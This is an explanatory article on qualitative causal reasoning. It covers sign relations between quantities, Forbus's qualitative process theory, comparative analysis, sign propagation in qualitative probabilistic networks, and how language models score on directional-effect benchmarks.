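# Qualitative causal reasoning: predicting whether a change in one quantity raises or lowers another, and how well language models do it

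## What does it mean that one quantity rises or falls with another?

Qualitative causal reasoning means working out whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes, without numbers for either. It uses knowledge such as the fact that a smoother surface gives less friction. People rely on this when they wax skis, though few could say by how much the friction falls. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on such knowledge since the 1970s, at first to build programs that could reason about boilers, springs and circuits. More recently they have used it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

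The friction relation means only that, of two surfaces alike in every other way that matters, the smoother one has less friction. It doesn't specify how much less, so sanding a plank might halve the friction or reduce it by 1%. It doesn't specify the shape of the curve either, so nearly all of the drop could come in the first minute of sanding or the last. The relation also leaves out delay. That hardly matters for friction, but "exercise improves fitness" has the same form, and a person who checks after two days will probably find no improvement.

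A qualitative relation is a statement that one quantity tends to rise or fall when another changes, with no amount given. Its direction is written as a sign, which is + when the two quantities move the same way, - when they move opposite ways (as smoothness and friction do), 0 when changing one has no effect on the other, and ? when the available knowledge is not enough to determine the direction.

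The phrase "goes down" can compare two situations, such as gravel and ice, or describe a change in one situation over time, as when a gravel path ices over. Forbus distinguishes these readings in *Unit A1.2 Qualitative Modeling*, a set of teaching slides from Northwestern University. A qualitative relation covers both. Comparative analysis means working out how two situations differ in one quantity from how they differ in another.

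### The formula behind the sentence

The relation is Y = f(X, other factors), where X might be smoothness and Y friction. The sign is + if increasing X while the other factors stay fixed always increases Y, and - if it always decreases Y. In both cases f is monotonic in X, meaning that the direction of the effect never reverses over the range under consideration. The claim is only that some such f exists, so we can make it without knowing what f is.

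Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, made this the basic link between quantities in a framework for programs that reason about physical change. The formal version has the name qualitative proportionality, and the usual notation is qprop or q+ for the increasing kind and qprop- or q- for the decreasing kind. Forbus's illustration is water in a cup, where the level rises with the amount of water. All of these formulas fit that one statement:

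- level = amount
- level = amount squared
- level = sine of the amount
- level = amount × temperature

Most of these formulas are absurd as physics, but the qualitative relation does not rule them out. Each fits only over a certain range. The square rises with the amount only when the amount is above zero, the sine only up to a quarter-turn, and the product only while the temperature is positive. So a qualitative relation always comes with a range, even when nobody mentions it. Water helps a houseplant grow up to a point, but too much drowns it, so no single sign describes the whole relation. Forbus's slides split such curves at the turning point and give each piece its own sign.

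*The Mathematical Bases for Qualitative Reasoning* (Iwasaki, Kalagnanam and Simon, 1990) points out that the same idea exists in ordinary calculus. If z rises with x while y stays constant, the partial derivative of z with respect to x is positive, and a qualitative reasoner keeps only the sign of that derivative. The paper also proves that any rescaling that keeps the order of the values leaves the sign unchanged. For example, if pressure grows with temperature, the square of pressure also grows with the logarithm of temperature. A qualitative relation can therefore connect things that have no agreed unit, such as sleep quality and stress, as long as their values can be ordered. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for instance, only ranks minerals, so fluorite, at 4, is harder than gypsum, at 2, but not twice as hard.

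### All else being equal

Qualitative relations depend heavily on the condition that other factors stay fixed, which is what people mean by "all else being equal". If you sand a plank and then put a heavier box on it, the box may be harder to push than before. This doesn't contradict the friction relation, because the weight changed too. A single observation seldom refutes a qualitative relation, since there is nearly always something else that might have changed. A single relation also seldom predicts what will actually happen. Lian and Forbus (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, describe qualitative proportionalities as partial information, which a reasoner has to combine into a fuller causal account. When two proportionalities push the same quantity in opposite directions, their signs alone may not determine the outcome.

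The phrase also requires the direction to be the same at whatever values the other factors are held fixed. This is plausible for smoothness and friction over everyday surfaces, but doubtful for many social questions. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a minimum-wage increase, whose estimated effect on employment can be positive in one place and negative in another, depending on regulation, enforcement and market conditions. In terms of the formula, f rises with X at some settings of the other factors and falls at others. "A higher minimum wage lowers employment" is therefore a proper qualitative relation only if the setting is specified.

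Epidemiologists use a version of this condition that is looser in two ways and stricter in one. In *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to drawing graphs of causes and effects, an arrow from A to Y gets a + only if intervening to increase A raises the distribution of Y over the population or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of Y's other direct causes. This is looser than Forbus's definition because it doesn't require a strict increase, and because a condition on a population allows exceptions among individuals. It is stricter because the change in A must come from an intervention.

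### Varying together, predicting and intervening

"Y rises with X" can mean three different things. It can mean that X and Y vary together in some set of cases (correlation), that seeing X helps us guess Y (prediction), or that changing X changes Y (intervention).

They can differ widely. Suppose the damage from a fire equals three times its size minus the number of crews sent, and the dispatcher always sends a number of crews equal to twice the fire's size.

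| Size of fire | Crews sent | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |

In the records, damage rises with crews, so the correlation has the sign +. An insurer who hears only that six crews went out is right to expect heavy damage. But suppose the fire chief reads the same records and decides to send four crews to the next fire of size 3, instead of six. Sending fewer crews raises the damage from 9 - 6 = 3 to 9 - 4 = 5, so the intervention has the sign -.

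The size of the fire is a confounder, a common cause of both quantities. The formula at the start of the example has the right sign because it gives the effect of crews *at a fixed size*, while the records mix that effect with the dispatcher's habit of sending more crews to larger fires. Sometimes a common cause accounts for the whole correlation, and changing one quantity has no effect on the other (sign 0). For example, ice-cream sales and burglaries both rise in summer, but closing the ice-cream stalls would not reduce burglaries.

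Prediction also runs in both directions, and intervention does not. Heavy damage is a good clue that many crews attended. In Forbus's slides a qualitative proportionality has a causal reading: changes in one quantity cause changes in the other, never the reverse, and no model may contain the relation both ways round at once. (The notation is a trap here. Forbus writes the effect first and the cause second, while some later datasets put the cause first.)

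Test questions do not always keep causation and prediction separate. *QUAREL* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018) is a set of 2,771 short story questions. In one of them, a toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the task is to say which surface has more resistance. The answer is the carpet. Reaching it requires reasoning from the effect (distance) back to the cause (friction), so the question is about prediction even though it relies on causal knowledge. The inference is legitimate as long as nothing else differs between the two runs, such as how hard the child pushed.

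Ordinary sentences also blur the difference between causation and correlation. Forbus's slides quote a weather handbook: "As the air temperature goes up, the relative humidity goes down." A reader who knows some physics takes this as cause and effect, but the grammar would be the same if it were only a correlation. Language models learn from sentences like this one.

### Why people settle for a direction

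People reason about the direction of a change mostly because the direction is all they know. Iwasaki and colleagues give the example of a person who steps outdoors and notices that it is warmer than yesterday without knowing the temperature on either day. They add a second reason, which applies even to people with good data. Someone may know the exact function for one situation but want a conclusion that holds across a range of situations, and often only the direction of the effect is the same in all of them.

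Programs may also have to reason about change without exact amounts. *Qualitative Process Theory* was partly a response to people's ability to draw sensible conclusions about physical processes from very little information, such as that water heated in a sealed container may eventually burst it. In biology, *Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* describes networks in which arrows link genes, compounds and biological processes. Each arrow is marked + or -, with no amount given.

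Many texts also express causal knowledge as directions of change. Friedman, Magnusson and Schmer-Galunder (2021), in *Extracting Qualitative Causal Structure with Transformer-Based NLP*, observe that people use relations such as "sleep decreases stress" in everyday language and formal teaching to skip unnecessary detail, or to hedge when the details are uncertain. Edwards and Berry (2010) found that most theories in management research also predict only whether two variables will be positively or negatively related.

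Edwards and Berry consider it a weakness for a theory to predict only the direction of an effect. The more rigorous a study is, the more likely it is to find that an effect differs from zero in one direction or the other, so such a theory has about a 50% chance of being supported by luck. A language model can also guess the right direction by luck.

### Scores, and what luck would earn

Researchers usually test a language model by giving it a prompt, the input text that contains the question and any instructions. Sometimes they first fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. A model's answers from a prompt alone reflect its general training, while a fine-tuned model may also have learned patterns specific to a particular question set.

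Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected from guessing. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *QUARTZ*, collected 3,864 questions with two options each, so guessing would average 50%. Three people who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 95.0%. A model that scores 70% is therefore less than halfway from guessing to human performance.

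When some answers are much more common than others, a model can score well above chance without any causal reasoning. EconCausal asks for the effect that a published economics or finance study reported, with four possible answers: +, -, none (no statistically significant effect) and mixed. If 57% of the right answers in such a set were +, a program that always answered + would be 57% accurate, more than double the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the four answers.

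Macro-F1 exposes this because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Of the times the program gave a particular answer, precision is the share that were correct. Of the cases where that answer was correct, recall is the share that the program got right. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program that always answers + has a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 1 on +, so its F1 for that answer is about 0.73. Its F1 is 0 on the other three answers, which brings its macro-F1 to about 0.18.

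Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 57.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.183 on EconCausal's economics questions, so it may well have been answering "+" to nearly every question. Larger models do better but also tend to favor "+". Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, the models Lee and colleagues tested got 78% of the "+" cases right but only 19% of the "none" cases.

### Reading, applying and knowing

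Whether a language model can handle the fact that one quantity rises or falls with another is really a question about three abilities.

Reading means extracting a relation from a text. Lian and Forbus work with sentences such as "When particles move more slowly, temperature is lower and an object feels ..." The system has to identify the two quantities, speed and temperature, and mark both as decreasing. The relation is positive because the quantities move in the same direction, but a careless reader or program can easily mark it as negative.

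Applying a relation means using one that somebody has supplied. In one QuaRTz example, the rule is that more rain causes damper surfaces, and the question is what *less* rain does to the land. This is a flipped question because it reverses the comparison in the rule. Matching words between the rule and the question gives the wrong answer, so the model has to infer that less rain makes the land drier. Half of the QuaRTz questions are flipped.

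Knowing whether one quantity rises or falls with another means being able to give the direction when nobody has stated it. EconCausal's simplest task tests this. The prompt describes the setting of a study and names the two quantities, and the model has to give the direction.

A model's score on questions that come with a rule partly reflects what it already knew, not just how well it applies the rule. The only way to tell how much is to ask the same questions without the rule. Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the QuaRTz questions without any rules, and it scored 68.8%. To check whether some quirk of the questions explained this result, they rebalanced positive and negative relations and separated the training topics from the test topics. The scores held up, which suggests that BERT already had some of the knowledge. It scored 73.7%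 with a rule that a search step had picked for each question, and 79.8% with the correct rule every time, which is only 11 points higher than without a rule.

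## How can a program work out the effect of a change from signs alone?

Long before BERT, researchers wrote programs that apply qualitative relations by explicit rules. In these symbolic systems, people write the knowledge as formal statements, and the program combines them step by step. For a simple chain of causes, the main rule is to multiply the plus and minus signs. Choosing the right relations and deciding which things to compare are harder.

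### From steam plants to processes

The method comes from qualitative physics, research that tried to give programs an everyday understanding of physical systems. *Qualitative Reasoning*, a survey of the field, describes about a decade of early exploration, then a surge of interest in the mid-1980s as industrial uses became apparent. De Kleer and John Seely Brown wrote one of the first papers, as de Kleer recalled in *A view on qualitative physics* (1993). De Kleer's 1979 doctoral thesis had already represented each quantity only by the direction of its change after a disturbance: increasing, decreasing, constant or indeterminate.

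Forbus tried to use that scheme in STEAMER, a project to build a tutoring program for operators of steam propulsion plants. In a 1993 retrospective, he recalled that a demonstration of a single valve took two weeks and was a great success. The next two months produced mostly failures.

One problem was thresholds. Signs of change are enough to work out that water on a lit stove gets hotter, but not that it will boil, because boiling depends on the temperature reaching a particular value. Another problem was the direction of causation, because an equation can be solved for any of its terms. A program that has only the equation heat = temperature × amount can hold the amount steady and correctly conclude that more heat raises the temperature. But it can also hold the temperature steady and conclude that more heat raises the amount of water, which is wrong because heating water does not add more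 of it.

Forbus dealt with this in the 1984 theory by assuming that physical processes, such as flowing, heating or boiling, directly or indirectly cause every change in a physical system. Heat flow can change the heat in the pan and water flow can change the amount of water, but processes can change the temperature only through those two quantities. So temperature is always the effect in this equation. Similar reasoning turns F = ma into the two statements qprop(acceleration, force) and qprop-(acceleration, mass), because pushing an object harder changes its acceleration, but accelerating it doesn't change its mass.

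### Two kinds of influence

Take a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. Five statements cover it, each with the effect written first:

- I+(amount of water, inflow rate)
- I-(amount of water, outflow rate)
- qprop(level, amount of water)
- qprop(pressure at the drain, level)
- qprop(outflow rate, pressure at the drain)

I+ and I- stand for direct influences, which act on a rate of change. With I+, the second quantity adds to the rate at which the first one changes, and with I- it subtracts from that rate, so the amount of water changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. In a qualitative proportionality, the effect instead depends on the current value of the cause. The water level rises while the amount of water is rising and stops rising when the amount stops changing.

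Suppose the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 6, so the tub gains 4 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 8 slows the gain to 2 litres a minute, but the water still rises. If the first statement were qprop(amount of water, inflow rate), a program would wrongly predict that the water falls.

The answer is different if we compare two tubs instead of following one. If both drains remove 6 litres a minute, the tub with the tap at 10 gains 20 litres in five minutes and the tub with the tap at 8 gains only 10. So "less inflow, less water" is true when we compare two tubs after the same time, but false as a forecast for one tub. Everyday language doesn't mark this difference. "Exercise improves fitness" sounds like a proportionality, but it is probably closer to a direct influence, since fitness can build up over weeks while the amount of exercise stays the same.

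The two kinds of influence also combine differently. Direct influences add up, so if we know whether the inflow or the outflow is larger, we know whether the water rises. Forbus makes the same point in *Building Domain Theories for Commonsense Reasoning from Language-Grounded Ontologies*, using the example of water poured into a leaky bucket. When several proportionalities affect one quantity, we usually don't know how they combine, because we don't know the function behind them. The theory doesn't allow a quantity to have both kinds of influence at once.

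Four of the five bathtub statements, all except the one about the inflow rate, form a loop in which more water means a higher level, more pressure, a faster outflow, and so less water. Forbus forbids loops that consist only of proportionalities, but this one is allowed because one of its links is a direct influence, which takes time to act. If the tub is deep enough, the rising water speeds up the outflow until it matches the inflow.

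### Building a model out of partial statements

Each of these statements is partial. The retrospective gives the example of a pipe, whose resistance to flow increases with its length and decreases with its cross-sectional area:

- qprop(resistance, length)
- qprop-(resistance, area)

A person can know the effect of one factor without knowing the effect of another, and learning the second doesn't make the first wrong. An equation, however, usually has to be rewritten to include a new factor.

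A program also has to know when a statement applies. Suppose that Q0 = (10 - Q2) × Q1. When Q2 is 4, Q0 is 6 × Q1, so it rises with Q1. When Q2 is 12, Q0 is -2 × Q1, so it falls as Q1 rises. When Q2 is 10, Q1 has no effect. This example is a variant of one Forbus uses in the 1984 paper to explain why proportionalities usually belong inside a description of a particular kind of situation.

Such a description, called a model fragment, lists the participants (the kinds of things it applies to), the conditions under which it is active, and the consequences that hold while it is active. For heat flow, the participants are two objects and a path that heat can take between them. The main condition is that the first object is hotter than the second. The consequences are that the flow rate increases with the temperature difference, and that the flow reduces the heat of the first object and increases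 the heat of the second.

To build a model, the program looks for things in the situation that fit the participants of each fragment, checks the conditions and collects the consequences. A pan on a hot stove fits the heat-flow fragment, and if its water reaches boiling point, the boiling fragment becomes active too. The program assumes it has found every process at work. Without that assumption it could not conclude that a quantity stays the same, because a process it missed might be changing that quantity.

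Fragments hold at an instant, but questions about distance or duration concern a whole episode. Qualitative process theory has a second kind of template for these, the encapsulated history, which also has participants, conditions and consequences. Recognising an episode means finding its category. The knowledge base that Forbus uses for this, NextKB, contains more than 82,000 concepts arranged from general to specific. Snowboarding comes under motion, so whatever holds for motion in general also holds for snowboarding. Snowboarding is also the sliding of one solid over another, which brings in friction. The two categories together give these statements:

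- qprop(distance, speed)
- qprop-(time taken, speed)
- qprop-(speed, friction)
- qprop-(distance, friction)
- qprop(temperature of the board, friction)
- qprop-(friction, smoothness of the surface)

People write most such knowledge by hand, though some researchers now use language models for part of the work.

### Multiplying signs along a chain

In sign propagation, a program works out the effect of a change by carrying its sign along the links between quantities. Suppose a snowboarder passes from snow to ice, which is smoother. The link from smoothness to friction is negative, so friction goes down. The link from friction to speed is also negative, so speed goes up. The link from speed to distance is positive, so the snowboarder goes further.

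Multiplying the signs of the links gives the same answer: - × - × + = +. Each minus link reverses the direction of the change, so an even number of minus links gives + and an odd number gives -. If any link is 0, the whole effect is 0; otherwise, if any link is ?, the whole effect is ?.

| Effect of a smoother surface on | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| friction | - | - |
| speed | - × - | + |
| distance covered in a given time | - × - × + | + |
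| time taken over a given distance | - × - × - | - |
| temperature of the board | - × + | - |

Multiplying the signs works because of the chain rule in calculus. The slope of distance against smoothness is the product of the slopes of the links between them, and the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors. For example, let friction be 10 - smoothness, let speed be 20 / friction, and let distance be 3 × speed. If smoothness increases from 2 to 5, friction falls from 8 to 5, speed rises from 2.5 to 4, and distance rises from 7.5 to 12. Other formulas with the same signs could give different amounts, but each quantity would still move in the same direction.

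The third and fourth rows of the table each apply only when one quantity stays fixed. A faster snowboarder travels farther in the same time, or takes less time to travel the same distance, but if both time and distance can change, the signs alone don't determine what happens. Forbus derives both conclusions from the formula distance = rate × duration by holding either duration or distance constant.

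The list above also contains a direct link from friction to distance, which may be only a shortcut for the path through speed. Both paths are negative here, but when two paths have opposite signs, multiplying the signs along each one doesn't determine the overall effect.

Multiplying signs is valid for links in the sense of section 1, where one quantity depends on another with the other factors fixed, but not for correlations. Suppose diners rate restaurants on food and service together. Across many restaurants, the rating will correlate positively with the quality of each, but food quality and service quality may be unrelated. Multiplying the two positive signs would then wrongly predict a positive correlation between them. A chain of published correlations can fail in this way even if every correlation in it is real.

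### Comparing two situations

The snowboarding question is really about a difference between two runs, one on snow and one on ice. Forbus called this kind of reasoning differential qualitative analysis and gave each quantity a value of 1, 0 or -1, depending on whether it is larger, equal or smaller in the second situation. Weld (1987), in *Comparative Analysis*, gave the problem its general name and a fuller method, with rules that a program could run. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

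1. Align the two situations. The run on snow corresponds to the run on ice, the snow corresponds to the ice, and the snowboarder corresponds to the same snowboarder.
2. Enter the known difference. Ice is smoother, so smoothness gets a +.
3. Pass the sign along the links. Friction gets a -, speed a + and distance a +.
4. Read off the answer. The snowboarder travels further on the ice in the same time.

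People hardly notice the first step, but a program needs a method for it. Klenk, Forbus and colleagues (2011), in *Using analogical model formulation with sketches to solve Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test*, worked on a test that employers use to assess applicants for technical jobs. In one question, two cranes each hold a boat, one further out than the other, and applicants must choose the more stable crane. A crane is less stable the further its load is from its base. The answer is easy once we know which distances to compare, but a program given the drawing might measure from the base of one crane to the boat held by the other.

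Klenk and colleagues solve this by analogy, using the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of how people match two descriptions. Each item in one description may correspond to at most one item in the other, and if two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too. According to the theory, among the matches that meet these conditions, people prefer those that preserve a connected system of relations over those that preserve scattered facts. Since each crane holds its own boat, matching the cranes also matches the boats, and the two distances then correspond.

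Weld's version compares a system with an altered copy of itself, so it is known from the start which parts correspond. Analogy extends the method to separate objects that resemble each other. In both versions, everything without a known difference counts as equal. The cranes might stand on different ground or be made of different materials, but the drawing doesn't show this, so the solver compares only the distances.

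Events that unfold over time also need alignment. Weld's main example is a block attached to a spring, sliding back and forth on a frictionless table. The intuitive argument is that a heavier block takes longer to complete a cycle because the spring's force stays the same, so the block accelerates less and moves more slowly.

The answer is right, but "moves more slowly" is false if we compare the blocks moment by moment. Suppose the light block takes 4 seconds to complete a cycle and the heavy one takes 6. Two seconds after release, the light block is momentarily at rest at the far end while the heavy one is still moving, so the heavy block is faster at that instant. The argument works only if we compare the blocks at the same position instead of at the same time, because at every point along the track the force on them is equal and the heavy block is slower.

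Weld calls the quantity used to line up the two histories a perspective, which in this example is position. Forbus's earlier version compared situations instant by instant over a single interval. Weld objected that this version could compare rates only if the interval lasted equally long in both situations, so it couldn't help with questions about how long something takes.

### From effect back to cause

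The procedure can also run from effect to cause, and for a single link the arithmetic is the same in both directions. One QuaRel question describes a snowboarder who goes much faster after moving from snow to ice, and asks which surface is smoother. The known difference is in speed, which is higher on ice and gets a +. Friction and speed move in opposite directions, so friction gets a -. Smoothness and friction also move in opposite directions, so smoothness gets a +, and the answer is ice.

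This inference is valid because speed = f(friction, push, slope), where f always decreases as friction increases. If push and slope are the same in both runs, equal friction on the ice would give the same speed, and higher friction would give a lower speed. The speed was higher, so friction must have been lower. The inference requires that any increase in friction changes the speed and that the other factors are equal.

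That second requirement is why the reversed link can't predict an intervention. If we tow the snowboarder behind a snowmobile, the speed goes up but the snow gets no smoother. The formula still holds, but towing raises the speed by changing the push, which the backward inference assumed was the same in both runs.

In practice we often don't know that the other factors are equal, so working backwards gives a list of possible explanations instead of one conclusion. The snowboarder may have been faster because of less friction, a steeper slope or a stronger push. Such a list is still useful for diagnosis. If a circuit's output voltage is too low, Weld suggests running the rules in reverse to find candidate faults, such as a capacitor with too high a value, which a technician or another program can then test.

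Some of Weld's rules for whole episodes do not hold in reverse, even with everything else equal. If an object is slower at every position along the same route, it takes longer. But a cyclist who takes longer may have been faster on the flat parts and slower on the hills. A program that reversed this rule would sometimes draw a false conclusion, although Weld thought the reversed rule could still be useful for generating guesses.

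### What the method guarantees

If every link has the right sign and the model as a whole is right, any direction the method gives is also right. Weld proved this for each rule of differential qualitative analysis and tested CA, a program based on the rules, on more than a dozen problems, including springs, an electrical circuit and a heat exchanger. CA always stops, but it sometimes gives no answer.

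*Theories of Comparative Analysis* (Weld, 1988) compares the sign rules with exaggeration, which means imagining an extreme version of the change. If the block on the spring had infinite mass, it would hardly move and a cycle would take forever, so a slightly heavier block should take slightly longer. Exaggeration solves more problems than the sign rules and often gives simpler explanations, but it is occasionally wrong because it assumes that the effect never reverses direction between the small change and the extreme one.

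For the model to be right, it must meet conditions beyond having the correct signs, such as the same events happening in both situations. A lower flame makes a kettle take longer to boil, but if the cook turns the stove off after five minutes either way, the kettle on the lower flame may never boil. The heat exchanger was an example of this, and CA has extra rules to detect when the order of events has changed and find a new sequence that fits.

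The program can't detect what its model leaves out. Weld concluded that an analytic technique is only as good as the model it works on. For example, if the block on the spring starts out faster, the rules correctly imply that it will stretch the spring further. They don't imply that the spring might break, because the model's spring law applies only to springs that stay intact.

One wrong sign in a chain reverses the predicted direction, and a second reverses it back, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that every link has the right sign. Suppose each link in a chain of three has a 90% chance of having the right sign, independently of the others. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time, so the prediction is correct 75.6% of the time. With ten such links, it is correct only about 55% of the time, little better than chance.

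## When do signs fail to settle the answer?

Signs can fail to give an answer even when every link in the model is correct. Suppose a shop sells 100 mugs a month at a price of 10 and then raises the price to 11. The shop earns more per mug but sells fewer mugs, and the signs of these two effects don't determine whether revenue rises or falls. Revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,045 if sales fall to 95, but drops to 935 if they fall to 85.

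Price affects revenue along two paths. The direct path has the sign +, and the path through sales has the sign - × + = -. To find the overall effect, a program multiplies the signs along each path and then adds the results according to this table:

| Add | + | - | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **-** | ? | - | - | ? |
| **0** | + | - | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

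The table follows ordinary addition. Two positive numbers always have a positive sum, but the sum of a positive and a negative number can be positive, negative or zero, depending on their sizes.

So "?" is the correct answer for anyone who knows only the signs. The shop gains if it still sells at least 91 mugs, but the signs don't include that threshold. A program that answered "+" would be right at 95 sales and wrong at 85, with the same signs in both cases. The answer "?" differs from "0" and from EconCausal's labels "none" and "mixed", which describe what a study found.

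A program can also guess by taking a majority vote among the paths. *Practical Causal Evaluation Metrics for Biological Networks* (2025) proposes ways to score a computed gene network against known positive and negative links. One of them adds up the signs of the paths from one gene to another, leaving out any path with an unknown link, and keeps the sign of the total. Two positive paths and one negative path therefore give a positive sign. This guess can be wrong because one strong path may outweigh two weak ones.

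*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 1998) distinguishes two causes of a question mark. Sometimes the signs leave out information that would settle the answer, such as the number of mugs sold at the new price. In other cases the effect itself reverses, so no single sign is always right, however much we know about the shop. For example, if sales always equal 200 - 10 × price, raising the price from 5 to 6 lifts revenue from 750 to 840, while raising it from 15 to 16 cuts revenue from 750 to 640.

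### Signs for uncertain effects

Many causes only change the probability of their effects. A flu shot makes flu less likely, but some people who get the shot still catch it. Michael Wellman developed qualitative probabilistic networks, which apply signs to such cases. His main account of them is *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990).

A qualitative probabilistic network is a simplified Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops whose arrows connect uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table with the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the quantities with arrows into it. Wellman kept the graph and replaced the tables with signs on the arrows. A yes/no quantity with five yes/no parents needs 32 probabilities in a Bayesian network, but only five signs in the qualitative version.

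For yes/no quantities, A has a positive influence on B if

Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x)

for every combination x of values of B's other parents. In words, B is at least as probable with A as without it, whatever the other parents are. A negative influence has ≤ in place of ≥, and a zero influence has =. If the inequality points one way for some x and the other way for others, or if nobody knows which way it points, the sign is ?.

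Two properties allow a program to compute with these signs. The first, transitivity, is that signs multiply along a chain. Suppose a storm raises the probability of a power cut from 0.1 to 0.5, and a power cut raises the probability of spoiled food from 0.2 to 0.7. If the storm affects the food only through the power cut, the probability of spoiled food is

- with a storm: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45
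- without a storm: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25

The difference, 0.20, is the product of the differences along the two links, 0.4 × 0.5, so its sign is the product of their signs. Under the second property, composition, the signs of parallel paths combine by the addition table above.

Influences can also interact. Two causes A and B have a positive additive synergy on C if

Pr(C | A, B) + Pr(C | not A, not B) ≥ Pr(C | A, not B) + Pr(C | not A, B)

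again for all values of C's other parents. Moving terms across the inequality shows what it means: A raises the probability of C by more (or lowers it by less) when B is present than when B is absent.

These definitions compare how probable B is in cases with A and in cases without it, and they don't require A to cause B. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) note in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that their analysis of such networks captures probabilistic conditions, not causal ones. For the fire records from section 1, a network with only two nodes, crews and damage, would correctly have a + on its arrow, although sending more crews reduces the damage.

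To read the arrows causally, we must also assume that each quantity is determined by its parents and an independent random disturbance, as *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) sets out. The graph must therefore include every common cause of two of its quantities. The two-node fire network fails this condition because it leaves out the size of the fire.

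### Passing signs through a network

Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, published the usual algorithm for finding how a new observation changes the probability of everything else in the network. It works as follows:

1. Give every node the sign 0.
2. Give the observed node a + if the observation is "yes" and a - if it is "no".
3. From each node whose sign has just changed, send each neighbour a message, which is the node's sign multiplied by the sign of the link.
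4. Add the message to the neighbour's current sign. If that changes the sign, repeat step 3 from the neighbour.

The algorithm always stops, because a node can change sign at most twice, once from 0 to something else and once more to ?.

Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, illustrate it with a fictitious medical network of four nodes. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they can also alter the bacteria in the gut, which causes diarrhoea too. The link from antibiotics to typhoid is negative and the other three are positive. Suppose we learn that a patient is taking antibiotics:

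| Message | Sign of the message | New sign of the receiving node |
|---|---|---|
| antibiotics to typhoid | + × - = - | 0 and - give - |
| typhoid to diarrhoea | - × + = - | 0 and - give - |
| antibiotics to altered bacteria | + × + = + | 0 and + give + |
| altered bacteria to diarrhoea | + × + = + | - and + give ? |

Typhoid has become less likely, but the effect on diarrhoea is undetermined.

The program sends no message from typhoid through diarrhoea to the gut bacteria. Two causes of the same effect may be unrelated, like food and service in the restaurant ratings of section 2, so a chain cannot pass through their common effect. But observing the effect can make its causes dependent. In Druzdzel and Henrion's example, fertiliser and weather on a farm are independent. After an extremely good crop, learning that the weather was extraordinarily good makes it less likely that the farmer used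 an effective fertiliser, because the weather already explains the crop. The full algorithm adds links for this case.

A single ? tends to spread. If diarrhoea had an arrow to "misses work", that node would become ? as well, even though the sign of the new arrow is known. In *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues (2000) trace the question marks back to the node where the conflict arises, which here is diarrhoea. Their algorithm replaces the ? with a conditional answer. If the path through typhoid is stronger, diarrhoea and missed work both become less likely, and if the path through the bacteria is stronger, both become more likely. The algorithm needs no extra knowledge, and it identifies the one comparison that would settle the question.

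Signs can also rule out bad options when they can't pick the best one. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, an early conference paper, Wellman considers a patient who may have a disease. A treatment improves the chance of a cure but can have side effects, and a test gives some indication of the disease but carries a risk of complications. The choices of whether to test and whom to treat give eight possible strategies. Signs alone eliminate five of them and leave three:

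- neither test nor treat
- test, and treat if the result is positive
- treat without testing

Testing and then treating regardless of the result, for example, is worse than treating without the test, since the test adds only the risk of complications. Testing and treating only the patients with *negative* results can be ruled out by comparing it with skipping the test and treating patients at random, with a probability equal to the share of sick patients who test negative. Both strategies treat the same share of the sick, but the random one treats no more of the healthy and avoids the test's complications. Treating at random can't beat the better of treating everyone and treating no one, so one of those two is always at least as good as treating only those who test negative, although the signs don't determine which.

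### What it takes to remove a question mark

Settling the remaining conflicts requires more knowledge, and the smallest addition is a rough idea of how strong each link is. Renooij and van der Gaag's 1999 paper divides links into strong ones, which change the probability of the effect by at least some cut-off, and weak ones, which change it by at most that much.

With a cut-off of 0.30, both links on the typhoid path are strong and both on the gut bacteria path are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, while the other path raises it by at most 0.09. The net effect can't be positive, so the ? becomes a -, though the strength of the effect remains unknown.

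The comparison works because both paths have two links. A path of three strong links guarantees a change of only 0.027, which a single weak link could outweigh, so the program has to record the length of each path. Experts must sort the links so that every strong one is at least as strong as every weak one, but they don't need to supply the cut-off. The answer is still ? when two strong paths have opposite signs.

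*Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks* (Parsons, 1995) resolves some ambiguous signs by identifying influences that make their effect certain whatever else happens. In one example, illness makes a hospital stay more likely and exercise makes it less likely, so the combined effect on an ill person who exercises is ambiguous, written "?". If illness instead makes a hospital stay certain, exercise no longer matters. Few real causes are this reliable, so the method rarely applies.

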